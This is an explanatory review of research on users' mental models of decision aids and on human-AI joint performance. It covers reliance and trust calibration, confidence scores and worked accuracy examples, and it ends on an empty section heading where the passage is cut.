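# What Users Need to Understand About a Decision Aid, and Whether Understanding It Improves Joint Performance

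## What is a mental model of a decision aid, and how is joint performance measured?

A decision aid is a system that recommends an answer or action to a person, who makes the final decision. The aid is sometimes wrong, so the person has to judge whether to follow each recommendation. Since the 1980s, psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have studied what people need to know about an aid to judge this well, and whether knowing it improves the final decisions.

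A hospital doctor is about to send a patient home when a program that reads the patient's record forecasts that the patient will be back within thirty days. The doctor can keep the patient another night, arrange for a nurse to visit, or ignore the forecast. The program draws on many thousands of past cases, far more than the doctor will ever see. But the doctor has talked to the patient and may have learned something that isn't in the record, such as that a daughter next door will keep an eye on the medicines. So there is reason to hope that the two together will do better than either alone. Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin (1989), in *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems*, a study for the US Air Force, describe the arrangement as one in which the system "supplements rather than supplants the human".

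### How an aid arrives at its advice

Many of the decision aids studied in the 1980s were expert systems, programs that reason from facts and rules collected from human experts. Stanford researchers built a famous one, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. One of its rules, which UT Austin's *Rule-Based Systems* prints in full, is roughly this: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to live without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. Lecture notes from MIT divide such a program into a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them.

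The rules form chains. In a simple example from *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, one rule leads from A to B and another from B to C, so a program given A concludes C. MYCIN mostly worked in the other direction. It started from a question, such as the identity of the organism, found the rules that could answer it, and then looked for the facts those rules needed. Either way, someone with enough patience can trace the chain afterwards and find the rule that caused an error.

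A machine-learning aid offers no such chain. Its developers use a training procedure that adjusts the numbers in a formula until the formula's outputs match the known outcomes in past records as closely as possible. A doctor can still make sense of a small formula, such as one that assigns a set number of points for each earlier admission. A large network may contain millions of numbers, none of which is a statement a doctor could agree or disagree with. The numbers also change whenever the developers retrain the program. Tolcott and colleagues worried about this in 1989, when self-learning aids were still mostly a research project, writing that to users such systems are "constantly changing and therefore difficult to comprehend".

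### What a mental model is

A mental model is a person's working picture of a system, used to predict and explain what the system will do. The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and runs them faster than real time to anticipate events before it has to act. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) recounts Craik's example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that forecasts the tides but looks nothing like the sea or the moon. Philip Johnson-Laird's later theory makes the stronger claim that a mental model is "iconic", meaning that its structure corresponds as far as possible to that of the thing it represents.

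A doctor might be able to predict the readmission program's output while having a completely wrong idea of how it works, much as the tide predictor gets the tides right without containing any water. Another doctor's mental model might match the program's actual workings. Researchers call knowledge of how a system produces its output a structural mental model. A functional mental model is knowledge of what the system does and how to operate it, without its inner workings.

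People can also "run" a mental model by imagining an input and working out the result, such as whether the forecast would change if this patient were ten years younger. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report of the US National Research Council, treats this as a key feature of mental models and contrasts it with rote. On one university computer system, many users printed files by typing two memorised lines of near-nonsense, changing only the file name. This worked, but it gave them nothing to reason with when something went wrong.

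Most real mental models are fairly poor. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Donald Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. Although all of them had experience with calculators, they pressed the clear button several times over, even on machines that did not need clearing. One woman wrote down partial results because she was afraid she would "mess up the memory". Norman concluded that people's models are incomplete, that people forget details and confuse similar devices, and that their ability to run their models is severely limited. He also found that they would rather press extra keys than think harder. Norman considered the extra clearing partly sensible, because it works on every calculator and saves the user from remembering which machine needs what.

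The user of a decision aid needs beliefs about when the aid is wrong, even if a crude picture of it might otherwise be enough, as it is with a calculator. A calculator's user needs no such beliefs because the calculator gives the right answer to anyone who presses the right keys.

The usual definitions allow for such beliefs but do not require them. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed how different fields used the term and found surprisingly few explicit definitions. They proposed defining mental models as the mechanisms by which people describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They admitted that even this definition hardly distinguishes mental models from knowledge in general, and warned of a science whose great result is that "humans have to know something in order to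 perform their tasks".

They also cite Paul Lehner and colleagues, who described in 1984 what a user's mental model of an expert system includes. The user understands that the program keeps its knowledge in rules, that the rules form a network, and that the program's explanations trace a path through this network. These points all concern how the system works, so a user could know them all without knowing whether the system is right nine times in ten or six, or which cases it gets wrong.

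### How it works, how often it is right, when it is wrong

A person can have any one of these pieces of knowledge without the others. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, counts a system's "limits and boundary conditions" as part of a good mental model. For a decision aid, the limit that matters most is the error boundary, which separates the cases the aid gets right from those it gets wrong.

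Suppose the readmission program is right for 80 of every 100 patients, and a doctor working alone is right for 75. One doctor knows that the program weighs age, diagnosis and earlier admissions, and has no data on the patient's home. Another doctor knows only that the program is right 80% of the time. That is a good reason to take the program seriously, but it applies equally to every patient, so it doesn't help the second doctor identify the 20 the program gets wrong.

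Suppose that 15 of those 20 mistakes fall among the 25 patients who live alone. The program gets 10 of these 25 patients right and 70 of the other 75. A doctor who knows this can follow the program for patients who live with others and use personal judgment for those who live alone. If the doctor gets 19 of those 25 right, the doctor and program together get 89 patients right, more than either would alone.

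The doctor who knows how the program works might well guess, from its lack of data on patients' homes, that it does badly with people who live alone. But the guess may be wrong, because living alone may matter very little or the number of earlier admissions may already stand in for it. The doctor would then be overruling good forecasts. How much it helps to understand the program's workings depends largely on how often such guesses are right.

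### How researchers find out what a user believes

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they have to elicit it. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that tried to do this for AI systems. It found that the choice of method depended more on the kind of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. This matters because the methods don't all measure the same thing.

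The obvious way to measure a user's mental model is a quiz, which is easy to score but covers only what its author thought to ask. Knowing the answers may also have little to do with using the system well. Rouse and Morris reported that in industrial process control, scores on tests of fundamental understanding did not correlate significantly with how well people ran the process. They also cited a review of seven studies of electronics troubleshooting, which found no correlation between tests of theory and performance on the job. In one of the seven, technicians knew the most theory and did their worst troubleshooting immediately after training, and three years later the pattern had reversed. Quiz scores alone cannot show whether the tests missed the knowledge people use or measured their knowledge accurately and that knowledge doesn't improve performance.

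Thinking aloud, Norman's method, gets closer to what people do during the task, but people can report only what they can put into words. Air traffic controllers, for instance, had trouble describing their "picture" of the traffic, which was probably more like an image than a set of sentences. Rouse and Morris add that a transcript shows what people are thinking about but gives little direct information on how they are thinking. People also give answers they believe they ought to give. In a study of process control, what operators said they would do differed from what they then did.

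A third approach is to ask users to predict the aid's next output. This tests whether they can use their mental model, even if they can't explain it well. But someone can predict well from surface patterns without understanding the mechanism, and the reason for bad predictions can be hard to identify. Three separate studies, one of them by Rouse, asked people to forecast the next values of a changing quantity, and each concluded that people gave the wrong weight to past values. Rouse and Morris later suggested that the participants may have been watching for something else, such as how often the quantity changed direction, and may have had the best possible model for the cues they were using. A doctor may also correctly predict that a decision aid will flag a patient without knowing whether the flag will be right, so a researcher who cares about the error boundary has to ask about errors.

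Finally, researchers can infer the model from behaviour. In one experiment that Rouse and Morris describe, people who had practised steering a system by hand were later better at spotting failures under automatic control than people who had only watched it run. The experimenters reasonably inferred that the two groups had formed different mental models, but this reveals little about what either model contained, because many different imperfect models would produce the same behaviour. The method can also become circular. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) notes that Bansal and colleagues, who studied how an AI system's errors affect people's mental models, used performance to measure how accurate a model was. This measure works for comparing kinds of error, but it can't show whether an accurate model improves performance, because using it assumes that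 it does.

Rouse and Morris doubted that better methods would ever remove the problem. They pointed out that researchers who study mental models are building models of other people's models, and that an engineer will tend to assume operators see a machine as an engineer does. They also suggested an uncertainty principle like the one in physics. A mental model keeps changing, and the harder a researcher probes its present state, the more the probing affects what it becomes. They called this "totally a conjecture", and the analogy with physics adds little, but the practical worry is sound. A doctor who has to answer twenty questions about when the program fails will start to think about its failures, and may go back to the ward with a different model. Rouse and Morris concluded that researchers should stop looking for the true model in someone's head and ask which findings are useful for design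 and training.

The problem remains forty years later. In a proposal for a workshop on mental models in human-AI interaction, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) complain that each method makes its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. They expect newer systems to make this problem worse because these systems are opaque, keep adapting, and increasingly act on the user's behalf. For example, a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list may send confidential data to an outside company.

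### How researchers score the person and the aid together

Joint performance is the quality of the final decisions that a person and an aid produce together. In most experiments, it is the share of final answers that are correct. The advice can be right or wrong, and the person can follow or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
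|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Good decision | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | The person catches the error |

Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. A person's trust is calibrated when it matches the aid's reliability. The table leaves out two complications. If there are more than two possible answers, a person can reject wrong advice and then pick another wrong answer. Also, a doctor who would have given the same answer without the program has not really relied on it, so some experimenters ask for an answer before they show the advice.

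Complementary performance is joint performance better than that of the person alone and of the aid alone. A little algebra shows why it is hard to reach. Say there are two possible answers, the aid is right in a share *p* of cases, and the person rejects a share *r* of the right advice and a share *c* of the wrong advice. Then

joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

and this exceeds the aid's own accuracy *p* only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pr*. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, *c* has to be more than four times *r*: a doctor who throws out 10% of the good advice must catch over 40% of the bad advice just to come out ahead of the program. With an aid that is right 95% of the time the factor is nineteen, and a doctor who throws out 10% of the good advice cannot make up the loss even by catching every error.

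### Do people and aids actually do better together?

In experiments so far, people working with an AI have not, on average, outperformed the better of the two working alone. The main evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which screened 5,126 papers and kept 74 that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. These papers, from January 2020 to June 2023, contained 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. The paper puts the effects on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

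People and aids together performed considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Someone who cared only about the measured outcome would therefore usually have done better to use the stronger of the two by itself.

Results varied widely around the average. When people chose among fixed options, as users of a decision aid normally do, the loss was 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, there was a gain of 0.19, though it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Results differed more by whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Showing users the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no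 significant difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves over the AI. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. The AI's accuracy can't explain why the combination beat the AI alone on birds but not on reviews, since it was the same on both tasks. A plausible explanation is that people who could hardly tell a fake review from a real one had little chance of noticing when the AI got one wrong.

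Their results cover only tasks that a person and an AI can each do alone, and only the set-ups researchers happened to choose. Reviews of medical research report similar findings. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the team beat both clinician and AI less often than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits but defined effectiveness inconsistently, so a reported benefit does not necessarily mean that the team outperformed the AI alone.

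In the most important update, from September 2026, Berger, Burton and colleagues (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*) re-examined all 74 papers to see what participants had been able to learn. It was usually very little, because the typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with such feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12), compared with −0.17 without feedback, but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when people also saw explanations (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

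This evidence is only suggestive. The figure of 0.30 is based on 24 effects, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies tested feedback by giving it to some participants and not others, so the papers with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the finding affects how to interpret the 2024 result, because most of the people whose performance Vaccaro and colleagues averaged never found out which answers were correct. Without that information, they had hardly any way to learn how often the aid was right, let alone when it was wrong.

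## What must a user know about an aid's errors to rely on it well?

A person who receives advice has to judge how likely it is to be right on the case at hand, and whether that is likely enough given what is at stake and how well the person would do alone.

### When to accept advice

Suppose that accepting a piece of advice brings a gain *G* if it is right and a loss *L* if it is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the aid is right on this case, and *V* the value the user can expect from deciding unaided. On average, accepting is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The user should accept when this is more than *V*, which is to say when

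*p* > (*V* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

Often the user is choosing between the aid's answer and their own, and a right or wrong answer has the same consequences whichever of them gave it. If the user alone is right with chance *a*, then *V* = *aG* − (1 − *a*)*L*, and the right-hand side of the condition for accepting the aid's answer simplifies to *a*. The choice then doesn't depend on the gains and losses, and the user should accept whenever the aid is more likely to be right than they are.

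The gain from a right answer (*G*) and the loss from a wrong one (*L*) affect when a user should accept advice if deciding alone takes effort. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derived how likely a recommendation must be to be right before a user should accept it instead of working the problem out. With *G* set to 1 and the effort written as λ, this threshold falls from *a*, the user's own chance of being right, to *a* − λ/(1 + *L*). In their example, the user never makes a mistake, the effort offsets half the value of a correct answer, and a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. This user should accept any advice with at least a 75% chance of being right, and so will knowingly let through some errors that they could have caught. Anyone scoring the results afterwards would count those errors as overreliance, although the user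 made the best choice available each time.

The user therefore needs an accurate view of their own ability as well as the aid's. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) analyzes the case where the aid's accuracy is fixed and the user's confidence varies from one question to the next. The user does best by switching to the aid's answer whenever their own chance of being right is below the aid's accuracy. A worker who is being watched and expects a penalty for relying on the AI will set this cutoff too low, and will keep some answers that they know are less likely to be right than the aid's.

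People often misjudge their own ability when they compare it with an aid's. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review of why people do or don't rely on automatic systems, describes an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. The review also reports that when a car navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it than drivers in an unfamiliar one. This may not be a bias, because the drivers who knew the streets had a better alternative to the aid.

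Telling people how likely they are to be right seems to help them rely on an aid well. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) showed some participants only the AI's confidence, and others the AI's chance of being right alongside an estimate of their own. When the AI was wrong but more than 70% confident, those who saw only its confidence made worse final decisions than the others. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) estimated that raising people's self-confidence from low to high would improve performance by 51.6% in situations where they were prone to follow wrong advice. That figure assumes perfect control over how confident people feel, which the paper describes as unrealistic. The study also found that lowering self-confidence should help where people reject good advice, so users need confidence that varies with the case.

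### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 cases, 60 routine and 40 unusual. The aid is right on 95% of the routine cases and 55% of the unusual ones. The person is right on 80% and 75%, respectively. The table shows how many correct decisions different policies produce.

| Policy | Routine cases (60) | Unusual cases (40) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept the advice | 57 | 22 | 79 |
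| Never accept it | 48 | 30 | 78 |
| Accept it on routine cases only | 57 | 30 | 87 |
| Accept it on unusual cases only | 48 | 22 | 70 |

A user who knows only that the aid is right in 79 cases out of 100, and that they are right in 78, will always accept the aid's answer. They will then get one more case right per hundred than they would alone. If they also know that the aid does badly on unusual cases, they can rely on their own judgment for those and get another eight right.

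Real users can't always tell whether a case is routine or unusual. If a user sorts each case correctly with probability *q*, they make an average of 48 + 9*q* right decisions on the routine cases and 22 + 8*q* on the unusual ones, or 70 + 17*q* in total. This beats always accepting the aid's advice when *q* is above 9/17, or about 53%. A user who sorts by coin toss gets 78.5 right, and one who sorts correctly 80% of the time gets 83.6.

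The threshold is as low as 53% only because the aid is poor at unusual cases. If the aid is improved to get 70% of them right, always accepting yields 85 and perfect sorting yields only 87. A user who sorts with probability *q* now gets a total of 76 + 11*q*, so *q* has to be above 82% for sorting to beat always accepting. As an aid improves on the cases it used to get wrong, the user therefore needs a more exact idea of its remaining errors, and having that knowledge improves the total by less.

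Following the aid about as often as one should isn't enough either. Suppose a user has heard that they should follow the aid on about 60 cases in 100, and accepts its advice on 60 cases picked at random. This user gets about 79 right, no better than someone who always accepts. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes measuring two losses separately, one from relying on an aid too much or too little and the other from failing to tell cases apart. The random user's entire loss, more than eight cases, comes from failing to tell cases apart, so an experimenter who looked only at how often the user accepted advice would not detect it.

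### What a user can learn from agreement and disagreement

The user has one more clue about each case, which is whether the aid's answer matches their own. Take a yes-or-no question on which the aid is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, and suppose that their errors are independent, meaning that the aid is no more likely to be wrong when the person is. Out of 100 cases:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
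|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | 56 | 24 |
| **Aid wrong** | 14 | 6 |

The user and the aid agree in 62 of the 100 cases, including those where both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same. Their shared answer is right in 56 of the 62 (90%). They disagree in the other 38 cases, and the aid is right in 24 of those (63%).

When the user and the aid disagree, the user should therefore be less confident in both answers. The aid's answer is still more likely to be right than the user's, but its chance of being right is much lower than its overall record of 80% suggests, and modest evidence about the particular case can be enough to make the user's answer the more likely one. When they agree, the user doesn't have to choose between answers, but the agreement can help the user decide whether a further test or a second opinion is worth paying for.

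Disagreements are also the only cases that show whether a person is relying on the aid, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. In the worked example, if the questions are yes-or-no and the errors are independent within each kind of case, the person and the aid disagree on about 33 of the 100 cases. Everything the user gains by sorting routine cases from unusual ones comes from these 33. The aid is right in 52% of them, so a user who knows nothing more would do about as well choosing at random. But it is right in 83% of the disagreements over routine cases and only 29% of those over unusual ones.

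The 90% figure for agreements depends on the errors being independent, and often they aren't. A doctor and a program that read the same record will both be misled if a nurse has typed in the wrong diagnosis. Both may also miss a rare disease that the doctor's teachers never mentioned and that hardly appears in the program's training data. Suppose that the aid and the person are each right as often as before, but both are wrong in 15 cases out of 100 instead of 6. They now agree in 80 cases and are right in 65 of them, or 81%, which is barely better than the aid's 80% on its own. Disagreements have become better evidence for the aid, which is now right in 15 out of 20. Agreement is even weaker evidence when users look at the advice before forming a view, because they may just be repeating it.

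People seem to prefer aids that make the same mistakes they do, even though agreement from such an aid is the weakest evidence that they are right. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared aids that made mistakes only where people also made them with aids that made mistakes only where most people were right. Participants thought the aids with human-like errors were more predictable, accurate and useful, and were more willing to accept their advice when it contradicted the participant's own answer. But when an aid fails only where its user fails, neither can catch many of the other's errors. Both kinds of aid in the study were extreme, and real aids probably differ less. Users have the best chance of catching mistakes that no person would make, but one explanation the paper offers for the preference is that such mistakes look egregious and so reduce trust in an aid more.

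### Misses and false alarms

So far, the aid's accuracy has meant a single number for each kind of case. But many aids either give a warning or stay silent, and their users need separate accuracy figures for warnings and silences.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients will return to hospital within thirty days. A program flags 80 of them, and also flags 90 of the 900 who won't return. It is right about 890 patients, or 89%. But only 80 of its 170 flags are correct (47%), while 810 of the 830 patients it doesn't flag stay out of hospital (98%). A doctor who hears "89% accurate" and applies it to a flag will trust the flag far too much. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to overlook how rare the event is, a habit psychologists call base-rate neglect.

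The doctor may still be right to act on the flags. Suppose a nurse's visit is worth 5 if the patient would otherwise have returned, a needless visit wastes 1, and without the program the doctor would send everyone home with no visit, which counts as 0. Then *G* is 5, *L* is 1 and *V* is 0. The acceptance rule gives a threshold of one in six, so the doctor should act on a flag even though it is more likely to be wrong than right.

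Designers often build this imbalance in. *A "Trust But Verify" Design for Course of Action Displays* (St. John, Manes and Osga, 2002) describes systems that warn drivers when they are too close to the car in front. Because a miss can end in a crash, the makers tune these systems towards false alarms, and passing cars or even signposts can set them off. A driver who knows this will look at the road before braking when an alarm sounds, and relax somewhat when there is no alarm. If the system were tuned to avoid false alarms instead, it would miss more hazards, and the same habits would be dangerous.

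### Information the aid lacks

St. John and colleagues were designing a display to help naval officers choose which aircraft should intercept an unknown plane. They argued that no automation has a single level of reliability, so users need "conditional trust", which depends on current conditions. Some of these conditions concern data, such as a sensor degraded by the weather. Others concern the program, which may be operating in circumstances its designers never planned for, or may leave out something relevant, such as a pilot's experience. In their driving example, fresh oil on the road lengthens a car's stopping distance. If the car's warning system doesn't account for the oil, a driver who notices it can predict that the system will fail to sound when it should, and can watch the gap ahead more closely for a while. They based all this on interviews with four experts and offered it as a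 design concept, so it is an argument about what users need rather than evidence that knowing these conditions helps them.

To use such knowledge, a person has to know both what the aid takes into account and what it leaves out. A doctor who raises the program's forecast because of a patient's age will count age twice if the program has already included it. Having a list of the aid's inputs is only a small part of knowing how it works, but it helps the doctor judge when the aid is wrong. The doctor still can't tell from the list how much a missing fact matters.

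### What a confidence score means

Some aids attach a confidence score to each answer, which looks like the *p* in the acceptance rule. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) separates two properties of such scores. A score is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is sensitive if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. In the worked example, an aid that gave 79% confidence for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for telling cases apart. An aid that gave 60% on routine cases and 40% on unusual ones would be badly calibrated, because its answers are actually right 95% and 55% of the time, but a user who had learned what the scores meant could sort every case correctly.

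Li and Steyvers tested how much sensitivity matters with 110 people, who watched moving coloured dots for three seconds and judged which of four colours was the most common. In each of 100 trials, they answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the correct one. Alone, they were right 55% of the time. Four of the five versions of the AI were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. With these versions, people's final answers were right 78% of the time when the separation was nearly perfect, but only 67% of the time, barely above the AI alone, when the confidence was uninformative.

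The fifth version was right only 55% of the time but also had nearly perfect separation, and people who used it reached 78% as well. That is close to their maximum of about 81%, which they would have reached by following the AI on every answer it got right and doing as well as usual on the rest. A less accurate aid can therefore be more useful, as long as people can tell when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers point out an important limit of the theory. A person who can only guess should always follow the aid, so only the aid's accuracy matters.

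Bansal and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They trained programs to be useful to a person who accepts confident recommendations and checks the others. Errors in the checked cases do no harm, so a program can make more of them if it makes fewer in the cases the person accepts. On one artificial dataset, their program lost over 16 percentage points of accuracy and still produced better results for the simulated team. But on all four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the team's realised score went down. The dot experiment is better evidence, though its experimenters could make the AI's confidence almost perfectly informative, which the developers of a real aid can't do.

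### Whether anything has changed

A user's knowledge of an aid goes out of date. If an update raises the aid's accuracy on unusual cases from 55% to 85%, a user who keeps overruling it on those cases will get 87 cases right overall, while accepting all of the aid's answers would now get 91 right.

An aid's overall accuracy can also change because the cases change, even if the aid stays the same. Knowing when the aid is wrong is then more useful than knowing how often it is wrong. Suppose the worked example moves to a hospital where 80 of every 100 cases are unusual. The aid's overall accuracy drops from 79% to 63%. A user who has learned only that the aid is right about 79% of the time, and so always accepts its advice, now gets 63 cases right, although they would get 76 right alone. A user who knows that the aid is good at routine cases and poor at unusual ones gets 79 right without learning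 anything new.

People are slow to notice such changes. Lee and See describe studies in which trust fell gradually after a fault appeared and recovered gradually after it was gone. People who first used a system when it was unreliable still trusted it less after it improved. A small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant one, and people were willing to rely on a faulty system if they knew about the fault in advance. This is sensible, because people can correct for a constant fault they know about.

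### Calibration, resolution and specificity of trust

Early researchers on these questions mostly wrote about trust. In *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids*, Bonnie Muir (1987) extended theories of how people come to trust each other to machines. Muir's goal was calibrated trust, neither more nor less than the machine deserves. Muir expected trust in a machine to develop as it does between people. The user would first see whether the machine behaved predictably, then come to regard it as dependable, and finally have faith that it would handle situations that had not yet come up.

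A calibrated user can be right about the aid's reliability on average but wrong about it in every case. In the worked example, a user might think the aid is 81% reliable on routine cases and 76% on unusual ones, which averages to the correct figure of 79% over the 100 cases. But the user alone is right on 80% of routine cases and 75% of unusual ones, so under the acceptance rule they accept all of the aid's answers and get 79 right instead of 87.

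Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman (1998) addressed this gap in a paper on trust in decision aids. The term resolution comes from them, and Lee and See define it as how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The user in the last paragraph has good calibration but poor resolution, because a real difference of 40 points in capability changes the user's trust by only 5. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) summarises the approach, which holds that the problem with decision aids is usually "inappropriate trust", a failure to understand the conditions in which the aid performs well or badly, rather than a steady tendency to trust it too much or too little.

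Lee and See kept both terms in 2004 and added specificity, which has two forms. Trust has functional specificity if it attaches to a particular part of a system, as when a doctor trusts a program's readmission forecasts but not its advice on doses. It has temporal specificity if it keeps up with changes in what the system can do. Operators showed some functional specificity in experiments with simulated process plants, where a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce their trust in other, similar controllers that worked independently. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) applies the same vocabulary to programming assistants.

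### What should users learn?

These three accounts lead to different advice. Muir's stages suggest that a user should begin by watching what the aid does. Cohen and colleagues would have the user learn the conditions that make the aid succeed or fail. Lee and See recommended teaching those conditions along with the aid's expected reliability, the mechanisms behind its behaviour and the use its designers intended.

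Lee and See cited evidence against Muir's order of events from a later experiment by Muir and Neville Moray. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with faith in it, and only afterwards judged whether it was dependable and predictable. Lee and See concluded that trust follows whatever information people have, in no fixed sequence. This seems right, because a new user of a decision aid has usually read or heard what it is for but has never seen it make a mistake. That is a reason to tell users about errors early.

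Cohen later treated trust as the conclusion of an argument that a person builds from evidence and can defend. Lee and See accepted this as a standard for how much trust is warranted, but doubted that it describes how people come to trust anything. They thought trust was partly a feeling, which guides people when a system is too complicated to understand completely and there is no time to calculate.

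The arithmetic supports Cohen and colleagues' view of what a user ultimately needs. To apply the acceptance rule, the user must know the chance that the aid is right on this kind of case, and neither an overall success rate nor a description of the mechanism provides that number. But a track record is often too short to estimate it from. Someone who has seen the aid handle ten unusual cases can't reliably tell an accuracy of 55% from one of 75%, and there is no record at all for a kind of case that has never come up. A user who understands how the aid works can at least make an informed guess, which is the best argument for Lee and See's longer list.

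Lee and See suggested that if joint performance depends on users understanding an aid, a simpler and less capable aid may sometimes be the better choice. They left this as a question for research, but the worked example shows when it could be true. Suppose that users of the original aid sort 70% of cases correctly and so get about 82 out of 100 right. A simpler aid, right on 90% of routine cases and 50% of unusual ones, gets 74 right by itself. If its workings are so clear that users sort 95% of cases correctly, they get 83 right with it. This advantage of about one case in a hundred disappears if users of the original aid can learn to sort 80% of cases correctly.

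## Did teaching people how an expert system works improve their joint results?

The main evidence that teaching people how an expert system works improved their joint results comes from three experiments that Paul Lehner and D. A. Zirk reported in 1987. They had a person and an expert system solve problems together, and divided the data between them so that neither could solve the problems alone. A 1989 study for the US Air Force by Tolcott and colleagues, including Lehner, describes how the experiments worked.

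Some participants learned nothing about how the system reasoned. Others read a short lesson on inference networks, looked at a diagram of one, and followed a simple example of how it works. An inference network is a map of an expert system's rules, where each point is a statement that may be true and each line is a rule by which one statement supports another. In a program that works out why a car won't start, "the starter only clicks" and "the headlights are dim" might both support "the battery is flat". A user who has seen this map knows that the clicking sound is evidence about the battery, and that someone has to report it to the program.

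Lehner and Zirk also varied whether the person and the system used the same method to solve the problem. People who had the lesson performed better than people who didn't, whether or not the methods matched. Those who had the lesson performed better when the methods differed than when they matched.

In the 1989 paper *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) credited the lesson with a "dramatic improvement" in results, although it gave people only a "rudimentary understanding" of the system. Neither account gives the number of participants or their scores, so the only evidence that the improvement was "dramatic" is one experimenter's description.

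The participants learned the task in a brief training session. Tolcott and colleagues point out that they weren't experts in the usual sense, with years of practice and settled ways of working. The comparison also favored the lesson, because the task required people to exchange facts with the system, and someone who knows nothing about a system can hardly tell what to offer it or ask for. On this task, the lesson on how the system worked also served as instructions for using it.

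### Why it might help to use different methods

Tolcott and colleagues took the result to mean that people and expert systems can complement each other by solving problems differently, as long as the person understands how the system reaches its conclusions. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that using different methods brings in more of the relevant facts. Suppose the car program works backwards, as MYCIN did, from a possible cause to the facts that would confirm it. If the program and the person both start with the battery, both will search for facts about the battery, and a fact about the fuel line may never come up even though one of them has it. A person who starts from whatever looks odd will bring in facts that the program wouldn't have prompted for.

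The drawback is that the program will keep asking questions that don't fit the person's own line of thought, and these will seem random to anyone who doesn't know what they are for. So different methods should help mainly people who have had the lesson. This fits the result, although Tolcott and colleagues don't report which way the comparison went for people without the lesson.

Different methods may also lead to different mistakes. Lehner and colleagues tried to estimate how much this helps. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and the user alone 60%. The user accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. They compared a user whose errors are independent of the aid's with a user who is never right when the aid is wrong. Joint accuracy was 68% for the first and 67% for the second, so they concluded that overlapping errors reduce joint accuracy slightly.

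That comparison has a flaw. For the first user, Lehner and colleagues assumed that considering and rejecting advice uses up time, leaving the user right in only 40% of those cases. For the second user, they dropped this assumption and went back to 60%. (The 68% also seems to be a slip, since their own formula gives 66%.) With 60% for both users, joint accuracy is 74% when the errors are independent, which is better than the aid alone, and 67% when they overlap, which is worse. Lehner and colleagues suggested that the popular idea of designing aids to mimic human experts "may be misguided", and the corrected figures support this suggestion more strongly than the original ones.

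### Working together and catching mistakes

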